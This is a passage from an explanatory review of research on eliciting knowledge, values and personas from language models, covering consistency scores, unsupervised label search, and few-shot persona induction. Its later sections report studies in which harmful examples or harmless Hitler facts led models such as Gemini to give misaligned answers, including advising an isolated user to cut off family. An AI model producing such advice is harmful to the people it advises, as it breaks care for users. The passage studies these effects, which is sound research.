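The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two overlaps, which is low if either one is low. These are the scores for Mistral 7B on MMLU, where 1 would mean identical verdicts:

| Method | Extra spaces | Shuffled options | Typing errors | One example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Stated confidence | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Classifier on activations | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
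| "None of the above" | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Needs more information? | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Is the answer right? | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

Across the three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, shuffling the options brought the score as low as 0.27. The paper's abstract gives a figure of around 40 per cent, which matches Mistral's result in the first row. Larger models were not reliably more consistent.

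The score was only 0.04, even though the method gave the same verdict with and without the example on 79 per cent of the questions. The verdict was rarely that Mistral lacked knowledge, and the questions that received this verdict with the example were almost all different from those that received it without. The single example spoiled the test of what Mistral didn't know, probably because Mistral copied the example's reply that no more information was needed.

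The methods also contradicted one another. On HellaSwag, the "none of the above" method and the stated-confidence method agreed about Mistral on only 7 per cent of questions, compared with 54 per cent on MMLU. Two methods that decided by coin toss would agree half the time, so 7 per cent agreement means that one method accepted nearly everything and the other rejected nearly everything.

A badly set threshold can produce that result. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues found that the usual procedure sometimes set the threshold as high as 0.98, rejecting almost every answer, or as low as 0.01, accepting almost all of them. On HellaSwag, replacing such extreme values with 0.5 raised the stated-confidence method's consistency under shuffled options from 0.05 to 0.48. So part of the disagreement comes from how much confidence is counted as knowledge, not from which answers the model is more confident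 of.

The researchers blame the methods for the inconsistency, not the models, but the models' answers changed too. The probability method had a high score, 0.97, when they added an example, but Mistral gave the same answer both times to only 68 per cent of the questions that the method classified as known both times. Each question has one right answer, so Mistral answered at least 32 per cent of these questions wrongly at least once, even though the method classified them as known. And if shuffling the options changes a model's answer, the model may have been guessing, so a change of verdict could be correct.

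### What "knows this fact" can mean

Some of these disagreements arise because researchers define knowing differently. Petroni and colleagues counted a fact as known if the model completed one sentence correctly. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) has the model answer the same question ten times and counts a fact as known if no wrong answer is more frequent than the right one. This rule still accepts a correct guess if the model makes it consistently.

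*Inside-Out* (2025) instead collects many possible answers to a question and tests whether the model scores the right ones above the wrong ones. A model can pass this test even if it rarely writes the right answer, but the result depends on which wrong answers the tester includes and how they are worded. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), paraphrasing only the wrong options lowered accuracy on an easy science test by about 12 to 13 per cent for models with 1 to 8 billion weights.

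Other definitions require the model to use the fact, so the number of facts counted as known depends on the task. *Prompting Large Language Models with Partial Knowledge for Answering Questions* (2025) counted 110 items of one kind as known when the model had to answer a question, and 436 when it had to judge whether one statement followed from another. The paper attributes the difference to the second task, which it says needs only a simple use of knowledge. The second task's answers are also easier to guess, because there are only a few possible ones.

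Researchers can also look for the fact inside the model. *LUMOS* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on the activations of a 7-billion-weight model did relatively better than the model's own answers, and takes this as evidence that the model had encoded facts it failed to retrieve. The gap was smaller at 13 billion weights and reversed at 32 billion. But a classifier can learn regularities from its training facts, as the prompt searches did, so its success doesn't prove that the model could use the information.

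Wu and colleagues point out that their own method tests only one kind of knowledge. A model that continues "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin" has related Germany to Berlin as it relates France to Paris, but it may not connect that relation with the word "capital". A model that correctly completes "The capital of Germany is" does make that connection, but it may not treat the France-Paris and Germany-Berlin pairs as alike. Neither result guarantees that the model can correctly answer a question about where Germany's parliament sits.

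A tester therefore has to choose a definition that suits the purpose. Someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot needs to know whether it consistently answers correctly when people ask in ordinary ways. Someone checking whether a model retains dangerous information should also count a fact that the model produces only after seeing fifty examples, provided that the examples did not reveal it.

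## Getting true-or-false judgements without trusted labels

A tester needs a list of right answers to count the facts a model has stored. No such list exists for claims that experts can't check, and the usual list may be wrong for claims that most people get wrong. Asking the model directly often fails, because base models may do little better than guessing when a prompt has no examples. But examples need labels, and if people supply them, their mistakes enter the prompt. A capable model may then pick up the pattern in those mistakes and answer as those people would have, regardless of what it learned in training.

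Some researchers have therefore tried to get the labels from the base model itself, an approach called unsupervised elicitation.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation, or ICM. It starts with a set of unlabelled claims and searches for the True and False labels that fit together best. One part of the fit is mutual predictability, which measures how well the model predicts each label when the prompt contains all the other claims with their labels. The other is logical consistency, which a program checks with simple rules. Two different answers to the same sum, for example, can't both be right. The score combines the two:

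```
score = α × Σ_i log P(label i | claim i, all other labelled claims)
        − number of contradictions
```

The number α sets how much predictability counts. Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: (1) lying is more harmless than honesty, (2) honesty is more harmless than lying, (3) cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and (4) the reverse of claim 3. Some of the 16 possible labellings are:

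| Claims 1 to 4 | Contradictions | Do the labels predict one another? |
|---|---|---|
| True, True, True, True | Two | Yes, trivially |
| False, True, True, False | None | No, honesty is good in one pair and bad in the other |
| True, False, True, False | None | Yes, if "harmless" means "harmful" |
| False, True, False, True | None | Yes |

The third labelling is as logical and regular as the fourth. The fourth scores higher only because the model has learned from its training text what "harmless" means.

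Checking every labelling is impossible for more than a handful of claims, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick a claim, favouring unlabelled ones with a logical link to a labelled claim, and give it the label that the model finds most probable after the others.
3. If two claims now contradict each other, try every consistent pair of labels for them and keep the pair with the highest score.
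4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls by an amount d, keep the change anyway with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.
5. Go back to step 2. The search can return to an old claim and relabel it.

Step 4 stops the search from settling too early on a poor labelling. With the published settings, the search would accept a 5-point fall in the score about 61 per cent of the time at the first iteration, but only about 1 per cent of the time after 2,000 iterations. Step 3 is necessary because the score alone left many contradictions. That is unsurprising, because with α at its usual starting value of 50, the formula penalises a contradictory pair no more than a 4 per cent drop in the probability of a single label.

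Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 base models with four tasks. In GSM8K the model judges solutions to school mathematics problems, and in TruthfulQA it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca it decides which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless, and in Gender it decides which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, after the models had learned from different labels:

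| Task | Dataset's own labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Gender | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

For Alpaca, the labels in the first column are one person's opinion of each pair, while the test labels are the majority view of four people, so the labels ICM beat were noisy. On Gender, human annotators got only about 60 per cent right.

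ICM's labels also worked better in many-shot prompts than equally accurate labels with randomly scattered errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes are the model's own, which makes the labels useful for testing the model's judgement but is also a reason not to treat them as ground truth.

"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" includes a task designed to make its method, ICM, fail. In each pair of poems, the "better" one was whichever mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance. Preferring poems that mention the sun is a consistent rule, but so are countless others, and nothing in what a model has learned about good poems favours this one.

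### What simpler prompts achieve

ICM has several ingredients, and the results don't show which of them matter. To find out, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested much simpler methods on the same four tasks in January 2026. They measured success as the share of a gap:

```
share recovered = (accuracy with the method − accuracy with no examples)
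                  ÷ (accuracy with many correct examples − accuracy with no examples)
```

The simplest method was a few-shot prompt with random labels, half True and half False. As in the earlier random-label experiments, such labels can't teach the model which claims are true. Yet two randomly labelled examples recovered 53 to 93 per cent of the gap on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca. Random labels could therefore produce much of the improvement that had seemed to come from searching for coherent labels.

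Their second method, bootstrapping, replaces the random labels with the model's own answers. The tester first has the model label a batch of claims with no examples in the prompt. Eight of those claims, four labelled True and four False, become the examples for labelling a new batch. Answers from the second batch then fill a longer prompt, with up to 128 examples, for the final test. No correct label enters at any stage. The two methods did very differently from task to task:

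| Task | Random labels | Bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | One example came within a point of correct labels | Little left to gain |
| GSM8K | Levelled off at about 61%, against 68% with correct labels | Needed at least two rounds to help much |
| TruthfulQA | Four examples added about 13 points | Each round came closer to correct labels |
| Gender | Did worse than no examples | One round matched correct labels |

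Gender shows the danger of quoting only the share recovered. The model already scored about 75 per cent with no examples and only about 78 with many correct ones, so it evidently recognised the task from the question alone. Random labels had little to add and could only confuse matters. (Wen and colleagues had reported a wider gap, from about 65 to about 80 per cent, perhaps partly because of the stray space in their prompts.)

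Bootstrapping did best when the researchers also removed contradictions between rounds. The combination recovered 83 to 100 per cent of the gap. Fine-tuning the model on such labels, instead of putting them in a prompt, recovered 91 to 99 per cent. Choosing only the model's most confident answers helped on TruthfulQA after one round but made little difference after two.

But removing contradictions brings in outside information. For Alpaca and Gender, the program uses the fact that exactly one claim in each pair is true. For TruthfulQA, it uses much more, because both studies grouped the answers to each question by their correct labels and required each group to share one label. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The rule forces the model to label all four true or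 all four false. If the model confidently labels one of them false, the rule makes the other three labels correct as well. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule to allow a comparison but warn that it may have inflated the scores, so ICM's 90.9 per cent on TruthfulQA is weak evidence that coherence finds truth.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM. They used the official code with settings that the original researchers confirmed, but the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46 before the search had labelled all 256 claims. On Gender, accuracy reached about 65 per cent and then fell to about 60. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Either a search that had drifted to a coherent but wrong labelling or a fault in the software would produce this pattern. In both cases, a tester with no correct labels could not have known to stop at 75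 per cent.

ICM also needs a lot of compute. It runs the model on every labelled claim each time it considers a new one, so the compute grows with the square of the number of claims. Labelling 256 claims with the 70-billion-weight Llama took hours on four high-end GPUs, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

After these results, Fabien Roger, who worked on both studies, wrote in the forum discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that he was now more sceptical that mutual predictability is what makes ICM work. Another commenter, who had tried to replicate the method, thought that logical consistency and the words naming the concept, such as "truthfulness", mattered more. Mutual predictability may still matter indirectly, because the model predicts each bootstrapped label from other labels.

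How closely the unsupervised methods match fine-tuning on correct labels also depends on the amount of data. The results were nearly equal with training sets of about 2,000 claims. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly 10 points, while the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or fell to 50 to 55 per cent. Large sets of correct labels probably teach the model something new, which methods that rely on its existing knowledge cannot do.

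### Where the right answers come from

If nobody supplies correct labels, it is odd that accuracy rises at all. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer an explanation. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability, which the model can calculate one answer at a time:

```
coherence = log P(answer 1) + log P(answer 2 | answer 1)
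            + log P(answer 3 | answers 1 and 2) + ...
```

ICM's score is closely related, but each label depends on all the others, not just the earlier ones. In this account, the missing supervision comes from pretraining. Before seeing any labels, the model already gives some whole sets of answers a higher probability than others. These probabilities are its prior, and the search finds a set to which the prior gives a high probability. Qiu and colleagues prove that the guarantee on accuracy is best when the prior is close to the process that generates the right answers.

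A base model's prior comes from text that people wrote, so a coherent set of answers tends to be right when most writers are right. If most writers share a misconception, answers that repeat it may be just as coherent as the correct ones, and more probable under that prior. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence in reinforcement learning. Rewarding a model for confidence or for agreement among its own answers amplified its initial preferences, which helped when confidence correlated with correctness and failed badly when it didn't.

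Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested a simple version of this by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each with one right and one wrong solution. The test compared the probability of the right solution with that of every wrong solution the errors could have produced, so that 50 per cent meant no preference. The model with 86 million weights gave the right solutions 59.0 per cent when the errors were random, but 48.8 per cent when they all followed one false rule. This contrast did not always hold. Smaller models showed no preference for right solutions even when the errors were random, and right answers were preferred to those produced by one false rule of a different kind. Still, a model can evidently prefer regular patterns whether or not they are true.

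### When another feature stands out more

The four tasks were also easy cases for unsupervised elicitation. About half the claims in each were true, every claim had a right answer, and no other feature of the text stood out more than whether the claim was true. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues removed these conditions one at a time. They tested prompts with no examples, with random labels and with bootstrapped labels, as well as several probes, which read an answer from the model's internal activations. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) had already proved that features unrelated to knowledge could satisfy the consistency test used by one such probe.

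The first test added a distraction to GSM8K math problems. The prompt contained a right and a wrong solution and a question about which was more correct, preceded by a remark that a professor had given a certain answer. The professor's answer matched one of the two solutions at random, so the remark was no evidence of which was right. With this remark, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their normal accuracy when the distraction was extra punctuation in one solution, and within 2 when it was a change of tense. Llama 3.1 8B seems to represent who agrees with an answer far more prominently than how the answer is written.

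The researchers then used texts that naturally had two features. LIAR is a collection of political statements in which truth and political leaning are unrelated. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method identified it. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers still matched leaning better than truth for every method except one group of probes. An 8-billion-weight model may have stored too little about these statements to judge their truth, which would leave leaning as the only one of the two features it could identify.

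That explanation is less plausible for the paper's other dataset, a collection of comments from news sites, because recognising sexual content takes no special knowledge. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. Bootstrapped prompts were the exception, but they failed on LIAR, so a tester can't rely on them to get answers to the question asked.

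These results show that the concept named in a prompt is a less reliable guide to what the test measures than it seems. A tester may write "factually correct" in the prompt and get answers that are consistent with one another but reflect political leaning rather than factual correctness.

### When most claims are true

Unequal numbers of true and false claims cause a different problem for bootstrapping. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 claims are true and that the model judges 80 per cent of each kind correctly. It will label 206 claims False, but only 8 of them are false. If a prompt then uses equal numbers of examples labelled True and False, almost all the True labels will be right and almost all the False labels will be wrong, so about half the labels in the prompt will be wrong.

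Most methods worked surprisingly well when Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions from none to all. Two of the probes did at least as well when every solution was wrong as when half were wrong, but considerably worse when every solution was right. An imbalance need not ruin prompting on this task, perhaps partly because even prompts with random labels recover much of the gap.

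### Questions without a right answer

For the last test, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and used the 70-billion-weight Llama. A good method would give correct solutions high truth scores, wrong solutions low ones, and opinions something in between. Scores for mathematics should therefore be widely spread and scores for opinions closely bunched, which the researchers captured in a measure of relative confidence:

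```
relative confidence = ½ Var(maths)
    ÷ [ ½ Var(maths) + ½ Var(opinions) + ¼ (mean maths − mean opinions)² ]
```

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two averages are equal and the mathematics scores have nine times the variance of the opinion scores, the result is 90 per cent. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, it is 50 per cent. Every method that used no correct labels had a result below 60 per cent, including some that separated right from wrong solutions well. Many judged the opinions at least as confidently as the mathematics.

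A low figure can arise in two ways. Some probes had learned to distinguish mathematics from politics, which pushes the two averages apart. More troublingly, bootstrapped prompts ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct, according to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the researchers' March 2026 post on the same work.

A slight lean toward liberal answers in the first round could put more of them among the examples labelled True. The next prompt would then look more like a test of whether an answer is liberal, and the lean would grow. The final labels could predict one another very well and contain no contradictions, so they would score highly under ICM even though they had nothing to do with fact.

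Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it needs less compute and has similar accuracy, and they concede that mixing school mathematics with politics is unrealistic. They also tried combining many probes, and training probes on an easy task with known answers, such as comparing two numbers. Both approaches helped sometimes, but not reliably. They worry most that such failures would go unnoticed, because these methods are most useful where testers have no correct labels to check whether the model has been sorting claims by the wrong feature.

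A high score can be hard to interpret even when labels exist. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to 2,024 everyday moral judgements, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. On all four open base models they tested, ICM's labels matched crowd workers' labels at least 81 per cent of the time. On another benchmark, ICM raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 65 to 86 per cent for commonsense morality, but only from 52 to 60 per cent for judgements about which of two outcomes was more pleasant.

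Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have a latent capacity for moral reasoning. But the collection of everyday judgements is explicitly a record of what its participants thought, whether or not they were right. A model that had only learned which acts people like them disapprove of would score just as well.

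## Values and personas: revealed by the examples or created by them

Answers that seem to express a model's own values raise a similar doubt. Given a prompt with eight examples of harmful advice, one Gemini model told a user who felt isolated abroad to stop speaking to friends and family back home. The examples may have revealed a disposition the model already had, or they may have specified a character, and the model wrote what that character would write.

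### What each reading predicts

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have a single persona, as long as the values stay the same. A single answer therefore can't establish a persona, and a tester has to vary the questions and the setting:

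| Test | If the examples uncovered a disposition | If they specified a character |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions after the same examples | The disposition shows in many answers | The character's views show in many answers |
| The same text, presented as something to read | The disposition still shows, at least sometimes | The model answers as its usual self |
| Examples from a different character | Traces of the disposition remain | The answers follow the new character |
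| Other models | Results depend on the values each model acquired in training | Results depend on how well each model knows the character and how readily it continues a pattern |

The most popular test is to ask the model questions unrelated to the examples, but this is less useful than the other tests because it can't show whether the examples revealed the model's values or created a persona. A reckless model would give reckless advice on many subjects, and so would a model writing as a reckless adviser.

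Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This somewhat blurs the distinction between revealing a persona and creating one. They cite Askell and colleagues, who in 2021 turned a base model into a rudimentary assistant by showing it fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully. If this account is right, a chat model's ordinary manner is also a character, and examples that displace it don't necessarily expose anything underneath.

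Marks and colleagues leave open whether the underlying model has goals of its own, apart from any character. If it does, a few answers in a character's voice would be weak evidence about those goals, because the model could produce such answers whatever its goals were.

### An S-shaped curve

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, wrote down a formula for how examples bring out a persona. As in the toy calculation about Marie Curie, each example is evidence that raises the odds, but here later examples count for less than earlier ones:

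```
log-odds of the persona = b + γ × N^(1 − α)
```

N is the number of examples, and b is the log-odds before the model has seen any. The number γ sets how strongly the examples count, and α sets how quickly additional ones lose weight. The probability of an answer that fits the persona is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). The table shows two invented cases, with γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5:

| Examples | Persona with b = −6 | Persona with b = −3 |
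|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 50% |
| 16 | 50% | 95% |
| 36 | 95% | 99.8% |

These probabilities form an S-shaped curve when plotted against the accumulated evidence. A given amount of evidence hardly changes a probability near 0 or 100 per cent but changes one near 50 per cent a great deal. A model can therefore seem unaffected by the first few examples and then change abruptly, even though every example has worked in the same way.

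Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. The prompts contained up to 128 questions about whether the model would say a given statement, each with the answer that fitted the persona. The answer was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the rest, so a model could not score high just by favoring "yes". The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

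They also tried steering, which adds a set of numbers to a model's activations to push it towards a persona. In the formula, steering adds a constant to the log-odds, so the model should need fewer examples to reach the halfway point, or more if the push is in the opposite direction. The formula's predictions for held-out steering strengths had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities.

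That shows the curve describes average behaviour well, but not that the model calculates odds, because the researchers fitted four numbers to the data and many processes produce an S-shaped curve. They also assumed only two possibilities, the persona and its absence, and tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

The starting value b is the closest thing in the formula to a disposition. But even a persona with a very low b approaches 100 per cent if the prompt contains enough examples, so a model's eventually answering like a psychopath is weak evidence about its starting point. The number of examples it needed is better evidence, although this also depends on γ, which measures how clearly the examples point to the persona. The test questions concerned the same trait as the examples, so the experiment couldn't show whether the persona would spread to other subjects.

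### Harmless facts about a dictator

In a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Berczi, Kim and colleagues looked for that kind of spread. Their examples were biographical questions with first-person answers, all true of Adolf Hitler. Each fact, such as a favourite kind of music or a birthplace in Austria near the German border, was harmless and did not identify him by itself. After giving the model a varying number of these facts, they asked it one of five questions about identity, such as the speaker's name, or one of five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question 20 times, and another model judged the answers.

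With about six facts, half of Llama 3.3 70B's answers about identity matched Hitler, and with fifteen nearly all did. The curve fitted Bigelow and colleagues' formula. Answers to the unrelated questions got worse at about the same point, and their alignment score fell from about 92 to about 53 out of 100. The post also gives a figure of 20 to 30 per cent at 32 facts and doesn't explain the difference. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell only from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler up to about 90 per cent of the time, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80.

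The facts contained no politics or ethics, so the name and the opinions must have come from training. In that sense, the prompt did bring out latent knowledge of Hitler. A historian given the same clues could also name him and guess his views on gender roles, but this wouldn't show that the historian shared them.

A further experiment favours the reading that the examples specified a character. Berczi and colleagues mixed the Hitler facts with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers, such as "an AI has no birthplace", and put tags around only the Hitler facts. The model answered as Hitler nearly every time when the final question also had tags, but stayed closer to the normal assistant's answers when it had none. Moving the tags to the assistant's answers reversed the result. If the facts had uncovered an existing disposition, we would not expect it to depend on the tags.

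The method worked less well, or not at all, with other material. Prompts about US presidents led to president-related answers 40 to 60 per cent of the time. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names had essentially no effect, even with 90 examples. Earlier researchers had used the same three datasets for fine-tuning, and models trained on archaic bird names answered as if it were the nineteenth century. So a few-shot prompt can fail to bring out a character that fine-tuning brings out. Berczi and colleagues suspect that a prompt works only if its examples point to a coherent character that is common in the training text.

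In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) repeated the procedure with fifteen other characters, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon. On average, Llama 3.3 70B took on the character in 10.4 per cent of answers after six facts, 25.1 per cent after ten and 50.4 per cent after 32. The rate varied widely between characters, reaching 80 to 100 per cent for famous people and staying at zero for obscure ones. Five of the fifteen were generic types, such as a 1930s radio engineer, so the model had no real person to recognise. The threshold of six facts is therefore specific to Llama playing Hitler and isn't a general property of the model.

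### Playing a character without believing it

A commenter on the LessWrong post put fifteen of the Hitler facts into a single message to Llama 3.3 70B and got replies that discussed the exercise. One reply suggested that the user was assembling somebody's profile, and another included a guess at the period and country of "the person being described". The researchers answered that they had seen the same thing, that models infer that the user wants them to adopt a persona, and that inducing one with examples is "largely role-play". They still consider it a form of persona selection because many models also show the character's typical behaviour. Their early results suggest that fine-tuning produces something deeper.

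To test this, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones. They collected false statements that each character would have believed, such as the view in Darwin's time that an invisible "aether" carries light, and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. If Llama came to treat Darwin's beliefs as true, the probe's scores for those beliefs should rise.

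They didn't. After 32 facts about a character, the scores for both kinds of statement fell, though the scores for the character's own beliefs fell less. Even this difference was mostly unrelated to the particular character. It measured 0.88 on the probe's scale with the right person's facts and 0.67 with facts taken from the other characters. (Sturgeon and colleagues write that such substitutes do not reproduce the effect, but their own figures support this only for the smaller model they tested, Qwen 3 8B.)

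They also tested a version of Llama that they had fine-tuned on 300 answers in a character's voice. They presented the character's false belief as the model's own statement, then objected that many experts disagreed. The model gave the character's identity in 98.4 per cent of answers but defended the false beliefs only 14.2 per cent of the time. It often withdrew the claim while still speaking as the character. Models given only a prompt defended such beliefs even less often. A more thorough training procedure, which also taught the model to describe itself as the character, raised the figure to 62.3 per cent.

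These results fit role-play better than a change in the model's beliefs, and they fit the discovery of hidden beliefs even less well. But they concern beliefs about facts. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds, and nobody has shown that a probe for truth can detect whether a model has taken on a character's values.

### The same advice as examples and as documents

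Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow subject to unrelated ones. Researchers first saw it after fine-tuning, when models trained to write insecure code, for example, began to express a wish to harm people. A few-shot prompt can have a similar effect. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (August 2026) asked whether this was caused by the harmful text itself or by the way the prompt presented it.

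The researchers took harmful answers about personal finance and extreme sports from public datasets and drew ten separate sets of eight for each subject. Each set appeared in two kinds of prompt, with its answers worded and ordered the same way. One presented the answers as examples for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to continue, and the other presented them as excerpts from documents for it to consult. Gemini answered 64 questions after each prompt, which gave 640 answers for each combination of subject and presentation. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each of Gemini's answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

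| Subject of the advice | Misaligned after examples | Misaligned after documents | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 points (19.8 to 41.1) |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 points (22.0 to 41.6) |

The difference was positive for all ten sets in both subjects, ranging from 11 to 44 points. Some of the 64 questions were close to the subjects of the advice, so Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 35 unrelated to money, physical risk, health or crime. The differences hardly changed, at 27.4 and 30.0 points. The rates after documents were slightly higher on these questions, at 1.1 and 1.4 per cent. On a new set of questions with four prompt layouts, the rate after documents was zero in seven of eight cases but 11.4 per cent in the other, so presenting text as a document doesn't always prevent the effect.

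Two people independently labelled 320 of the answers without knowing which prompt had produced them, and a third settled the six cases where they disagreed. They found misalignment in 31.3 per cent of answers after financial examples and 26.3 per cent after sports examples, compared with none and 1.3 per cent after documents. The model judge's figures for the same answers were similar. In a second audit, one person checked 80 answers from the follow-up experiments, confirmed all 14 that the judge had labelled misaligned, and found 20 more. The judge's figures therefore understated the effect in some of those experiments.

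A prompt with examples differs from one with documents in several ways. It includes the original questions, for instance, and it stops where the next answer should begin. To find out which differences mattered, Liu and colleagues presented one set of financial advice in several further ways:

| How the prompt presented the advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Examples to continue | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
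| Questions and answers, labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A record of an assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
| The same record, with a request to carry on in that manner | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had no effect unless the prompt presented the answers as behaviour to continue. The content also had to be harmful. Asking the model to carry on in the manner of the documents produced 54.3 per cent misaligned answers when the documents were harmful, and none when they contained sensible advice of the same length. A system message, which a model treats as having more authority than the user's, could also cancel the request. When the message told Gemini to treat the text as untrusted evidence, the rate of misaligned answers fell from between 40 and 56 per cent to zero.

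### Why this counts against a fixed trait

If Gemini had a lasting tendency to give reckless advice that exposure to harmful text could bring out, the documents should have brought out more of it. They contained the same advice, and the model could evidently use them, since it imitated them when instructed to. A tendency that disappears when the text is relabelled is hard to call a fixed trait of the model.

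A defender of the disposition reading could reply that dispositions are often conditional. A glass is fragile even when nobody drops it, and Gemini might be disposed to give reckless advice only when such advice has become normal in the conversation. The results are consistent with this, but Gemini continued the sensible advice just as faithfully, so the disposition they support is a readiness to continue whatever manner the prompt sets. Liu and colleagues concede that ordinary instruction-following would produce the same pattern, since a model that continues the behaviour in its prompt will be as harmful or as safe as that behaviour.

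The prompt doesn't supply everything, though. Eight answers about investments contain nothing about what a person would wish for or how society should be run, yet Gemini extended their attitude to such questions. Marks and colleagues would explain this by the sort of person who gives such advice: text by people who are reckless with other people's money probably shows callousness elsewhere too, and a model trained on that text has learned the connection. The examples selected a character whose other attitudes came from the model's training. The prompt therefore shows that Gemini associates one kind of bad behaviour with others, but not that it prefers any of them.

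The results of a smaller run also don't fit the S-shaped curve. With one set of financial advice, Gemini's rate was 40.6 per cent after two examples, 39.7 after eight, 27.4 after 16 and 7.8 after 64. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues can't produce this fall, because each further example adds evidence for the persona. Gemini refused more often as the prompts got longer. Perhaps a long run of harmful answers is evidence both that the speaker is reckless and that somebody is trying to manipulate the model. But with only one set tested, the fall may have been due to the particular examples rather than their number.

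### What the differences between models reveal

Liu and colleagues ran the comparison on other models too. Some of their prompts used false beliefs instead of harmful advice:

| Model | Content | After examples | After documents | Answers per figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 640 |
| Grok 4.1 | Finance | 10.9% | 0% | 128 |
| Grok 4.1 | False beliefs | 12.5% | 0% | 128 |
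| Kimi K2.5 | Finance | 1.6% | 0.8% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | False beliefs | 6.2% | 0% | 128 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.5 | Both | 0% | 0% | 32 |

The zeros in the bottom row come from small samples. A model with no misaligned answers in 32 could still have a true rate of up to about 10 per cent, close to Grok's. Several open Qwen and Mistral models also showed no consistent difference, even with up to 128 examples. Most of them refused or became incoherent, and the measure doesn't count incoherent answers as misaligned.

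Still, the gap between Gemini and the models at zero is too wide to be chance. It measures how easily examples displace each model's usual character, which matters to anyone building a product around that model, but it doesn't show which models have better values. A model that has learned not to rely on patterns in its input would score zero whatever its values, and a model that is unusually good at following examples might score badly because of that skill.

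Models also differ in whose behaviour they will continue. Liu and colleagues presented harmful answers either as the model's own earlier replies or as the output of a software tool, and asked the model to continue in the same manner. Gemini did so in roughly half of its answers in both cases. Grok gave misaligned answers 35.2 per cent of the time when the financial advice appeared as its own replies, but only 1.0 per cent when it appeared as a tool's output. The difference was smaller for sports, at 19.0 and 1.9 per cent, and neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. If the pattern holds up, a test that used only one framing could make Grok look much safer than Gemini or only somewhat safer, depending on the framing.

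### Opinions and values in surveys

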